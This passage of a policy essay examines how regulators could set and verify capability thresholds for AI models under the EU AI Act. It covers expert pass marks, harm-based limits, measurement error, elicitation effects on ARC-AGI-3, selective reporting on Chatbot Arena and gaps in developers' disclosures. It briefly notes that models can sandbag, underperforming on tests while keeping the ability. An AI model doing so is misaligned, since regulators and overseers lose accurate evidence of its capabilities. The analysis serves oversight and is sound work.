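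The method does not depend on how good other models are, so it suits a fixed standard such as "competently". It could also exclude the autocomplete program without a long list of tasks. Experts in report writing would only have to agree on what a barely acceptable report contains.

But experts disagree. If five of them set pass marks of 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, the average is 65% with a standard error of about 3.5 points. A different panel could easily have averaged 60% or 70%. Twenty experts with the same spread of opinion would halve the error, but they wouldn't correct a bias they all shared. The choice of panel therefore matters, especially if many of the qualified experts work for AI companies.

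Even with a perfect panel, the pass mark is the average score of a barely competent candidate, so many such candidates will score below it by chance. On the four-question test, a candidate needs three correct answers to reach 65%. Given the probabilities above, and assuming the questions are independent, a barely competent candidate has a 56% chance of passing. A longer test makes each score more precise, but a candidate exactly at the standard will still fail about half the time.

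The bigger difficulty is that experts know what a barely competent trainee is like, but not what a barely competent AI model is like. Because models' abilities are so uneven, a model could score 65% with a pattern of mistakes that no examiner would accept in a doctor. A regulator could deal with the worst cases by adding a few questions that every model must get right.

Experts can also judge finished work directly, which helps when no answer key exists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations, including a more open-ended task in which models designed new AI tests and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the tests useful, yet rated newer models such as Claude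 Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, the best models had been "clearly below" it. A model could evidently be rated above the bar without producing a test that METR wanted to use, so a regulator would have to tell its judges exactly which standard to apply.

### Expected harm

A regulator worried about systemic risk could instead start from a harm and ask what level of performance would make it too likely. Suppose criminals make 200 attempts a year to shut down water companies' computers. Without AI, 1% succeed and each success costs €5 million, or €10 million a year in total. If a legislator will tolerate at most an extra €10 million in losses a year, the threshold should be the test score at which a model raises the criminals' success rate to 2%.

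This approach ties the threshold to its purpose. It also shows why competence can be the wrong standard for dangerous tasks. A translator who fails nine times out of ten is useless, but a criminal who fails as often may be able to try again without penalty. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88%.

However, the inputs are mostly guesses. If the criminals really make 2,000 attempts a year, the same €10 million allowance runs out when the success rate reaches 1.1%. The regulator also has to know which benchmark score corresponds to that rate, which requires experiments where people attempt the task with and without the model. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but base their decisions mainly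 on the capabilities.

Someone must also decide how much harm is too much. California's law on frontier models defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, described severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could far exceed a threshold based on California's figures and still fall below one based on OpenAI's.

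Google DeepMind and Anthropic have their own frameworks, but Vanschoren (2025) points out in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that the companies lack common standards. Vanschoren, who also worked on the reference-model proposal, warns that high capability does not always mean high risk. A model that is unremarkable in general may still be good at helping with cyberattacks. The study therefore proposes two triggers for the systemic-risk class: strong general capabilities and dangerous tendencies on safety tests. Every model would take a cheap capability test, and only those that passed a minimum level, raised warning signs or were meant for sensitive uses would take the expensive safety tests.

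To keep a model out of the class on these grounds, the regulator needs evidence that its capabilities stay below some level, which is hard to get for the strongest models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model had chosen poor measures of success on an open-ended task. By November, METR (2026) was also relying on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher to assess Claude Mythos 5.2. This is sensible when the tests are too easy, but it makes the result depend more on what the developer discloses.

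### Distance from the best models

The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a regulator can set the threshold at a fixed margin below those models' performance. The regulator then doesn't need to recruit human testers or forecast disasters, and the number of models that meet the threshold stays small as the whole field improves.

Someone still has to choose how far behind the leading systems to set the threshold. In the Epoch index's October 2026 scores, Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the leaders, so a threshold two points behind them would exclude it and one five points behind would include it. The Act doesn't specify a distance, and the scores give no reason to prefer one over the other.

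The line also moves quickly. Metavert puts the current doubling time of METR's 50% horizon at about 129 days. At that rate, a line set at half the leader's horizon is only about four months behind the leader and rises sevenfold in a year. If the regulator was worried about cyberattacks, a model that falls below the line because a competitor has released a better one is still just as dangerous, except perhaps where defenders have used the better model to fix weaknesses the weaker one could exploit.

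A relative threshold also depends on leading developers reporting their results honestly. If the developer of the strongest model understates its performance, the threshold falls for everyone, and weaker models may enter the class by mistake. Unreleased models create similar uncertainty, because the regulator may not know how good the best model is.

A relative threshold therefore works better for adding new models to the class than for removing old ones. The regulator could add an absolute minimum based on harm and keep any model above it in the class, even if that model falls behind the leading ones. "Competently" should mean the same thing every year, and expert judgement seems the best basis for defining it, with human results as a check.

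### Weighing the two errors

Wherever the regulator sets the threshold, measurement error will put some models on the wrong side of it. Wrongly including a model has different consequences from wrongly excluding one. Vanschoren warns that a class that is too broad could hold back innovation and burden small companies, while one that is too narrow could leave serious dangers without oversight.

Let p be the probability that a model really has the capability in question. If the regulator includes the model, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_inclusion. If it leaves the model out, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_exclusion. Including the model has the lower expected cost when

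p × C_exclusion > (1 − p) × C_inclusion

which is the same as

p > C_inclusion / (C_inclusion + C_exclusion)

If missing a capable model is nine times as bad as wrongly including a weak one, the right-hand side is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The regulator should then include any model with more than a 10% chance of being capable.

GPT-4o's combined benchmark score of 0.99, with its standard error of 0.13, shows what this means in practice. If measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, a model has a 10% chance of truly being at or above the line when its measured score is 1.28 standard errors below it:

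Working line = 0.99 − 1.28 × 0.13 ≈ 0.82

The difference of 0.17 is a safety margin. Its size depends on the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost of missing a capable model, compared with wrongly including a weak one | Include the model if p exceeds | Working line |
|---|---|---|
| One third as high | 75% | 1.08 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.99 |
| 3 times as high | 25% | 0.90 |
| 9 times as high | 10% | 0.82 |
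| 19 times as high | 5% | 0.78 |

Mistral Large scored 0.94, which gives it about a 35% chance of truly being at or above the line. The regulator should include it if missing a capable model is at least twice as bad as wrongly including a weak one.

The rule is simple because it makes several assumptions. It treats 0.99 as an exact standard, although that is GPT-4o's measured score. To judge whether a model is as good as GPT-4o, the regulator has to account for the errors in both scores. If those errors were independent, the working line would fall to about 0.75, but the drop is probably smaller because both models answered the same questions.

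The calculation also leaves out what the regulator knew before the test. Suppose models with similar training compute have an average score of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new model that scores 0.82 then has about a 26% chance of being capable. If similar models average only 0.6, the chance is about 4%. Training compute is therefore still useful after a test, because it helps the regulator decide how far to trust a surprising score.

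Another assumption is that all mistakes of the same kind are equally serious. Missing a model barely over the line probably matters much less than missing one far above it. How serious a mistake is also depends on the duties involved. Writing technical documentation for a weak model wastes some staff time, whereas the full set of systemic-risk duties could be a serious burden for a small company. A regulator could reasonably use one ratio for the basic duties and another for the systemic-risk class.

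The nine-to-one ratio is only an example, not a measured value. Choosing a ratio is a political decision. Regulators also can't wait for complete evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) expect that policymakers will often weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without much scientific evidence. To use the formula, a regulator must at least state how it values the two errors, so that others can object.

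The margin covers honest, random error. It gives only limited protection against a developer who deliberately understates a model's performance, because 0.17 equals about ten questions on GPQA-diamond. With the margin, a model with a true score of 1.5 would have to lose 0.68 instead of 0.51 to stay below the threshold, which is somewhat harder to hide.

Measuring more precisely is a better way to reduce both kinds of mistake. With four times as many questions of each kind, the standard error would halve, and the regulator could raise the working line from 0.82 to about 0.91 without increasing the risk of missing a capable model. The regulator could also test further when a score falls near the line.

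### Revising the line

Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a review every six months, and Vanschoren suggests extending it to safety benchmarks. At METR's current doubling time, the leading models' time horizon grows about 2.7-fold in six months. Revising a relative threshold only once a year would leave it badly out of date, while revising it monthly would make it hard for companies to plan a training run.

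Scheduling increases in advance is risky because forecasts go out of date too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra already considered the forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A law that had adopted a similar schedule in January would have needed correcting within two months.

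Changing the test can also change a model's classification, even if the model stays the same. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If the legal threshold were three hours, GPT-5 would have missed it under the old suite and met it under the new one.

The regulator should therefore separate changes to the test from changes to the standard. It can replace saturated or faulty questions every six months and adjust the pass mark so that passing still requires the same ability. The standard for "competently" should change rarely, and only for a stated reason. For high-impact capabilities, the regulator has to raise the threshold regularly, but fixed review dates would let companies prepare.

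### Publishing the line

Publishing the threshold lets honest developers test a model early, budget for the duties and challenge a wrong decision. A company with a mediocre model can also show investors that the extra duties don't apply. If the threshold were secret, companies could not know whether they were complying with the law, and a regulator would struggle to defend its decisions in court.

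Publishing the threshold also lets an evasive developer know how low a score must be to fall below it. The developer can then understate the result by only as much as necessary, which looks more natural than a very bad score. If the threshold were secret, the developer would have to guess, and might choose a score too low to fit the model's training compute or its reputation among customers.

Keeping some questions secret would preserve most of the benefits of publication. The regulator could publish the standard, the scoring formula, the reference model and a set of practice questions, but use other questions in the official test. Vanschoren notes that AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, already mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. Private questions protect well against a developer who trains a model on the answers, but less well against one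 who wants a low score, because a model can do badly on unseen questions too.

Publishing the threshold therefore favours honest firms mainly when someone other than the developer runs at least part of the test. If developers run every test and submit only the results, publishing it probably helps evasive firms more, because they would learn exactly which score to aim for. An honest firm would report the same score whether or not the threshold was public.

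## How a test can show less than a model can do

DeepSeek-R1 came third from last among the 33 models in Hobbhahn and colleagues' trial, with a combined score of −2.66. Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, scored −0.93, and DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had released a few weeks before R1, came fifth with 1.83. R1 is a reasoning model, and it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer.

The individual results show the fault. R1 got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing would give about 25% because each question has four answer options. A score that far below chance suggests that the model left many questions unanswered or avoided the right answers. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, got 80.5% on HumanEval's programming exercises but only 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that their table may contain more cases like R1's, and QwQ's MMLU-Pro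 score looks like one.

When unanswered questions count as wrong, a score combines two quantities:

Score = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

For example, if R1 was right on 70% of the GPQA questions it finished, it finished only about one in ten of the full set. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, also marks missing output as incorrect on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

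Refusals can also lower a model's score. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and this training can also make them refuse exam questions about toxins. Suppose a biology test has 200 questions, and a model refuses 60 and gets 126 of the other 140 right. Its score is 63%, although it was right on 90% of the questions it answered. Without the refusals, it might have scored anywhere from 63% to 93%, depending on how many of the 60 it got right.

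### Prompts, tools and memory

The prompt is the easiest part of a test to change. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose prompting every model to reason step by step, without worked examples. They expect that adding a few would make little difference on their question-and-answer tests. The prompt can matter more in open-ended work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wants, so people who know how to instruct it get much more out of it.

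For agents, tools and memory can matter far more than wording. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a test from March 2026 that puts a model into simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many moves it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the games that ARC Prize keeps private, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to the test setup. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and summarised old material, as its products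 do.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using software that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The results below all come from the public games, and nobody retrained GPT-5.6 Sol for any of them.

| Setup for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score |
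|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard setup | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues' software | 95.4% |

Part of the last gain came from Zeng and colleagues rerunning every game on which the model scored below 80, with more reasoning, and keeping the better result. Anyone can also adjust software to the public games. Even so, a regulator who had seen only the 13.3% would have badly underestimated the model.

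Newer models show the same effect at higher scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, explains that GPT-6.2 Astra reached this score with an adapted setup that preserves its reasoning between moves, and scored 70.3% with the standard setup. The table combines both sources and lists ARC Prize's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 as an adapted-setup result. This is an assumption, based on the figure being well above the standard result.

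| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Hobbhahn and colleagues would give every agent the same basic tools (a command line, Python and a file editor). They think this is enough because the regulator only needs to compare models, not find each one's best performance. That works if a plain setup lowers every model's score by about the same amount, but these results are a problem for the argument. The standard setup lowered Fable 5.2's score by about 17 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. If Fable 5.2 were the reference model, GPT-6.2 Astra would fall well short of it on the standard setup and beat it on the adapted one.

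ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fairest way to compare companies, according to the news site The Decoder. That setup is reasonable for a ranking, but the EU AI Act refers to what a model is "capable of", and the adapted result is better evidence of that. ARC Prize now reports both results.

### Reasoning time and repeated attempts

Developers let users choose how long a reasoning model works on a problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the total cost of each run.

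| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapted: score | Adapted: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard setup, the score rose by 45 points between low and maximum effort, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. A rule that specified this setup but not the effort would therefore give the tester a lot of control over the score. On the adapted setup, effort hardly changed the score.

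The run at maximum effort was the cheapest on both setups, so a higher score did not require more spending. This is probably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. Cost would therefore be a weak excuse for testing at low effort here, although longer reasoning may well cost more on other tests.

Repeated attempts raise scores too, if the tester counts the best one. When a model has a probability p of solving a task and makes k independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is:

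1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a task, it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Averaging the three runs, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, gives an expected score of 40%. Which number is right depends on the use. A programmer can run several versions of some code and keep the one that works, but someone who needs a translation from a language they can't read can't tell which of three is best.

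### Further training

In 2023, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas reviewed ways of improving a finished model, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They expressed each gain as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. For most methods, this was more than fivefold. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would do as well on the relevant benchmark as one trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, so it would barely raise the total.

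The methods also work in combination. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to run on a single graphics card and had it save confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files. One entry also used additional reinforcement learning. The best entry scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, and Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. A tester who tries one improvement at a time could therefore miss much of what a model can do.

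Almost any model could learn almost any task with enough training, so the regulator has to limit how much further training a test allows. One defensible limit is the amount that a customer, or someone who stole the model, could realistically afford.

### Four explanations for a low score

If a model scores well below what its training compute would suggest but is in fact much stronger, the developer may have made an honest mistake, as Hobbhahn and colleagues did with DeepSeek-R1. Or the developer may have noticed the odd score and not investigated because a low score was convenient. OpenAI looked for the fault in the ARC-AGI-3 setup because it wanted a higher score, but a developer hoping to stay below a threshold has no such motive.

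A developer may also deliberately choose test conditions that hold the model back. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this is unlikely on question-and-answer tests, where their proposal specifies the procedure in detail. They think it would be easier to do on agent tests.

Finally, the model itself may underperform without the developer's knowledge. Research has shown that models can sandbag, doing badly on some tests while keeping the ability. Mowshowitz lists sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about.

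The model has the capability in all four cases, so the cause doesn't matter for classification, but it matters a great deal for penalties and for deciding whether to trust the developer's other results.

| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Honest error | The logs show a technical fault. The same fault affects tests on which the developer wanted a high score, and the developer fixes it when told. |
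| Convenient lack of effort | Staff saw the anomaly or knew of a better setup and did nothing. Tests for customers got more time and money than tests for the regulator. |
| Deliberate under-elicitation | Staff chose the setup after seeing that it lowered the score, or discussed the legal threshold when choosing it. |
| Underperformance by the model | A competent setup with no technical fault still gives a low score, while the model does similar work well in ordinary use. |

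Detailed logs are the best starting point for checking whether a test understates what a model can do. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers went through 160 recordings of play, along with the models' reasoning, to understand why the models scored below 0.5%. That analysis prompted OpenAI to examine GPT-5.6 Sol's games, where it found the problem with the discarded reasoning, which the scores alone would not have revealed.

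However, logs can't show why somebody chose a setting. A regulator would need internal messages, budgets or testimony from staff to tell a lazy developer from a dishonest one. Even if a developer's mistakes all lowered the model's scores, that would be little evidence of dishonesty, because mistakes in elicitation nearly always lower scores.

The pattern of mistakes is more informative. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, four of them for the regulator, and three of the ten have faulty setups. If faults occur at random, the chance that all three are among the regulator's four is 4/120, or about 3%. That would justify an investigation but not a fine, because the regulator may have asked for the agent tests, which are the hardest to set up properly.

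### Which version the developer tests

A careful, honest test can still mislead if the developer tests a different model from the one it sells. A product name may not show which model was tested, because it can cover several. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6, a family of three models, at 92.5% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, but lists one of the three, GPT-5.6 Luna, separately at 59.6%. A company that said it had tested "GPT-5.6" could mean either result.

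Early versions also cause confusion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 72.9% on the same test in September 2026, and an updated version with nearly the same name scored 78.1% five weeks later. A developer that tests before training ends, as it may have to for an early notification, can truthfully report a score that is out of date by the release. Some models also keep learning from their users after release.

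Safeguards can also lower a model's score. The version that customers use may refuse many questions, so its score partly measures how cautious it is. Since the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to leave the systemic-risk class, a test for that class should use a version that answers the questions. The version on sale is still the right one for testing how safe the product is for the public.

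The developer might also test the model without the tools that customers get. The developer could argue that the law classifies models, and that search engines or code editors belong to the larger system. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They count fine-tuning, deliberate removal of knowledge and compression as changes to the model, but not better prompts, tools or ways of choosing among its answers.

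This distinction doesn't justify testing a model without tools. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored both 13.3% and 95.4%, and the higher score shows what it can do when well equipped. A model's classification can therefore become wrong even if nobody changes the model. A regulator who waits for a "new" model before testing again would miss the improvement.

### When a modified model counts as new

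If a modified model legally remains the old one, the developer may be able to keep relying on old test results. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to decide this partly by how much the model's behaviour has changed. They would measure the four abilities from Burden and colleagues' framework before and after the modification, and add up the differences:

Distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

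where a is the original model's score on each ability and b is the modified model's. A model whose distance exceeds some threshold would count as new, or at least meet one of the conditions. They leave the threshold to policymakers.

Suppose one update raises reasoning by 0.5 and the next raises comprehension by 0.5. The total distance from the original is then 1.0, while the largest change in any one ability is still 0.5. The paper considers both measures and prefers the total because it captures gradual change, but it does so only if the regulator compares each version with the last one it assessed. If the regulator instead compared each version with the one just before it, neither update would reach a threshold of 0.8 for counting as a new model. A developer could then keep improving a model in small steps without ever triggering a new assessment.

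Because the four abilities leave out knowledge, the distance might stay close to zero even if a developer removed most of what a model knows about dangerous chemistry, or added a lot more. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that such changes could affect whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, but don't pursue the question.

Their other measure, which Goel and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares two models' answers question by question, using the probability that each model gives to every answer option:

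Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If two versions have an observed agreement of 0.85 and an expected agreement of 0.60, their similarity is 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the four abilities because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. The question-by-question comparison seems at least as useful for a regulator who suspects understatement, because it can detect a weakness confined to one subject.

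Pacchiardi and colleagues found no established link between the cost or computation of a modification and the change in a model's behaviour, though a regulator might prefer those figures because behaviour takes work to measure. They also point out that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them. A modification could make a model far weaker while using well under the one-third of training compute that the Commission sets as its threshold for changes by other firms. A developer should therefore have to identify the exact version it tested and state how it differs from the one on sale.

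## How published results can mislead

A developer can test the right version of a model properly and still mislead people with what it publishes. Selective reporting means publishing or submitting only the results, tests or model versions that support the desired impression. In most documented cases, selective reporting makes a model look better than it is, because high scores attract customers. A developer who wanted a model to look weak could use many but not all of the same practices.

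Developers can leave out benchmarks to make a system look weaker as easily as to make it look stronger. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' data, Mistral Large averages 63.5% on four benchmarks and GPT-4o averages 63.8%. Mistral could put its model eight points ahead in an advertisement by reporting only the mathematics test, or three points behind in a submission to a regulator by leaving out only that test, and every number would be correct. Nothing suggests that Mistral did either, but a regulator can rule out the problem by naming the benchmarks in advance.

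### Choosing among many versions

The best-studied case of choosing among versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisers, LMArena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches. On the Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B, leaving out ties, is:

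P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. A model that is 38 points ahead should win about 55% of the votes, and one that is 100 points ahead about 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions at once and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for images, while Google had ten and academic groups had none.

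To find out how much this helps, Singh and colleagues entered pairs of models themselves.

| Pair of entries | Scores | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1052 and 1069 | 4 |
| Two versions of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 and 1097 | 9 |

They also ran a simulation, but it is less useful because its reported results differ between passages. In one, ten versions raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another, twenty versions raise it by about 50.

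LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. LMArena says that the simulated gains depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily, and that the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and disappears as new visitors vote. It also points out that any provider may test several versions, and that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap.

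LMArena is right about the margins, but the objection still holds. Two identical copies can differ by 17 points through luck, so a company allowed to choose between them can publish the higher score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought LMArena's first reply skipped the most interesting point, that companies could quietly withdraw their lower scores. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena has since promised to mark some new scores as "provisional" until 2,000 more people have voted.

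The same luck would help a developer who wanted a low score. The margins that Singh and colleagues report for their identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tested 27 identical copies and the errors were independent, on average the best copy would score about 22 points too high and the worst about 22 points too low. Later votes correct the error on the Arena, but a regulator who receives one set of results gets no correction unless somebody repeats the test.

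Companies can use real differences between versions to overstate performance more easily than to understate it. They can hide the low scores of unreleased models because nobody else can test them, but hiding a high score is difficult once the model is on sale, since customers can run public benchmarks themselves.

### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The launch text, which Willison reproduces, credited the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released to the public. According to a statement on Willison's site, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and LMArena changed its policies.

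Part of the high score came from how the answers were presented. The entry fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The version that Meta had actually released then ranked below rivals that were months old, according to the technology site Neowin. A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to get higher scores, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports Meta's explanation that it was experimenting.

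Meta disclosed the difference, but only in two or three words that a reader could easily miss. A developer seeking a low score could similarly report results from an early or heavily restricted version.

### Missing methods and missing comparisons

Readers often can't find out how a developer got its results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to new indicators and newly included companies, but some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but disclosed no figure in 2025.

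Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. Most published results on capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a low score was genuine or deliberately lowered, though the missing detail doesn't show that the results were wrong.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports in detail with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The reports were OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. McCaslin had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of the three analysts judged the report separately before all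 three settled their differences, and the companies could object.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one company, another eight were partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No company fully described its elicitation, gave an example question, or said what result would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues had picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the usual standard of reporting was probably lower.

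The version of a test that a developer uses can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone relying on OpenAI's report would have concluded that virology skills had stopped improving. OpenAI probably did not hide the progress deliberately, since it stated which version it had used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation on which to use.

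Leaving out a comparison with people can make a model's scores seem much less alarming. In the Gemini report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test than the model did.

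Developers who want to impress customers compare their models with weak competitors. A developer that wants to stay out of a regulated class would instead choose a very strong competitor, or leave out the people its model beat. A regulator can prevent both practices by choosing the reference model and the human comparison group itself.

Naming an outside tester in a report provides only limited reassurance. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers often mention such testers only briefly and give few details of the testers' methods, though some testers publish more themselves.

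### Late reports and models kept in-house

Published research often understates what AI can do because it is out of date. *Frontier Lag* covers 12,668 academic papers and compares the models they tested with the best one publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch index, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so the dates behind that figure are partly estimates. In the 746 papers that do state a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Neither figure includes the time that passes between testing and someone reading the paper.

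*Frontier Lag* finds that about half of the abstracts it reviewed draw conclusions about "AI" in general, and that only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. It doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith. A provider arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities could therefore find plenty of honest papers to cite. A regulator should give such papers little weight unless they name the same model version and settings.

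Developers sometimes don't publish results they promised. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework provides for a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

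The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that this broke California's law, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment of loss of control. The missing tiers are poor evidence that OpenAI wanted its models to look harmless, because the company gave Astra the older framework's highest cybersecurity rating, but they leave outsiders without a rating for loss of control.

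A developer can also keep its strongest model for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to report on models that staff consider too powerful to release. Withholding a dangerous model may be responsible, but the public and possibly the regulator then see only weaker models, and a threshold based on the best model they know of will be too low.

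This practice has no counterpart that overstates capability, since a company can't attract customers with a model they can't see or use. Some disclosure does exist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on how it covers unreleased models. The same month, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

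### Disputes over whether a model crossed a threshold

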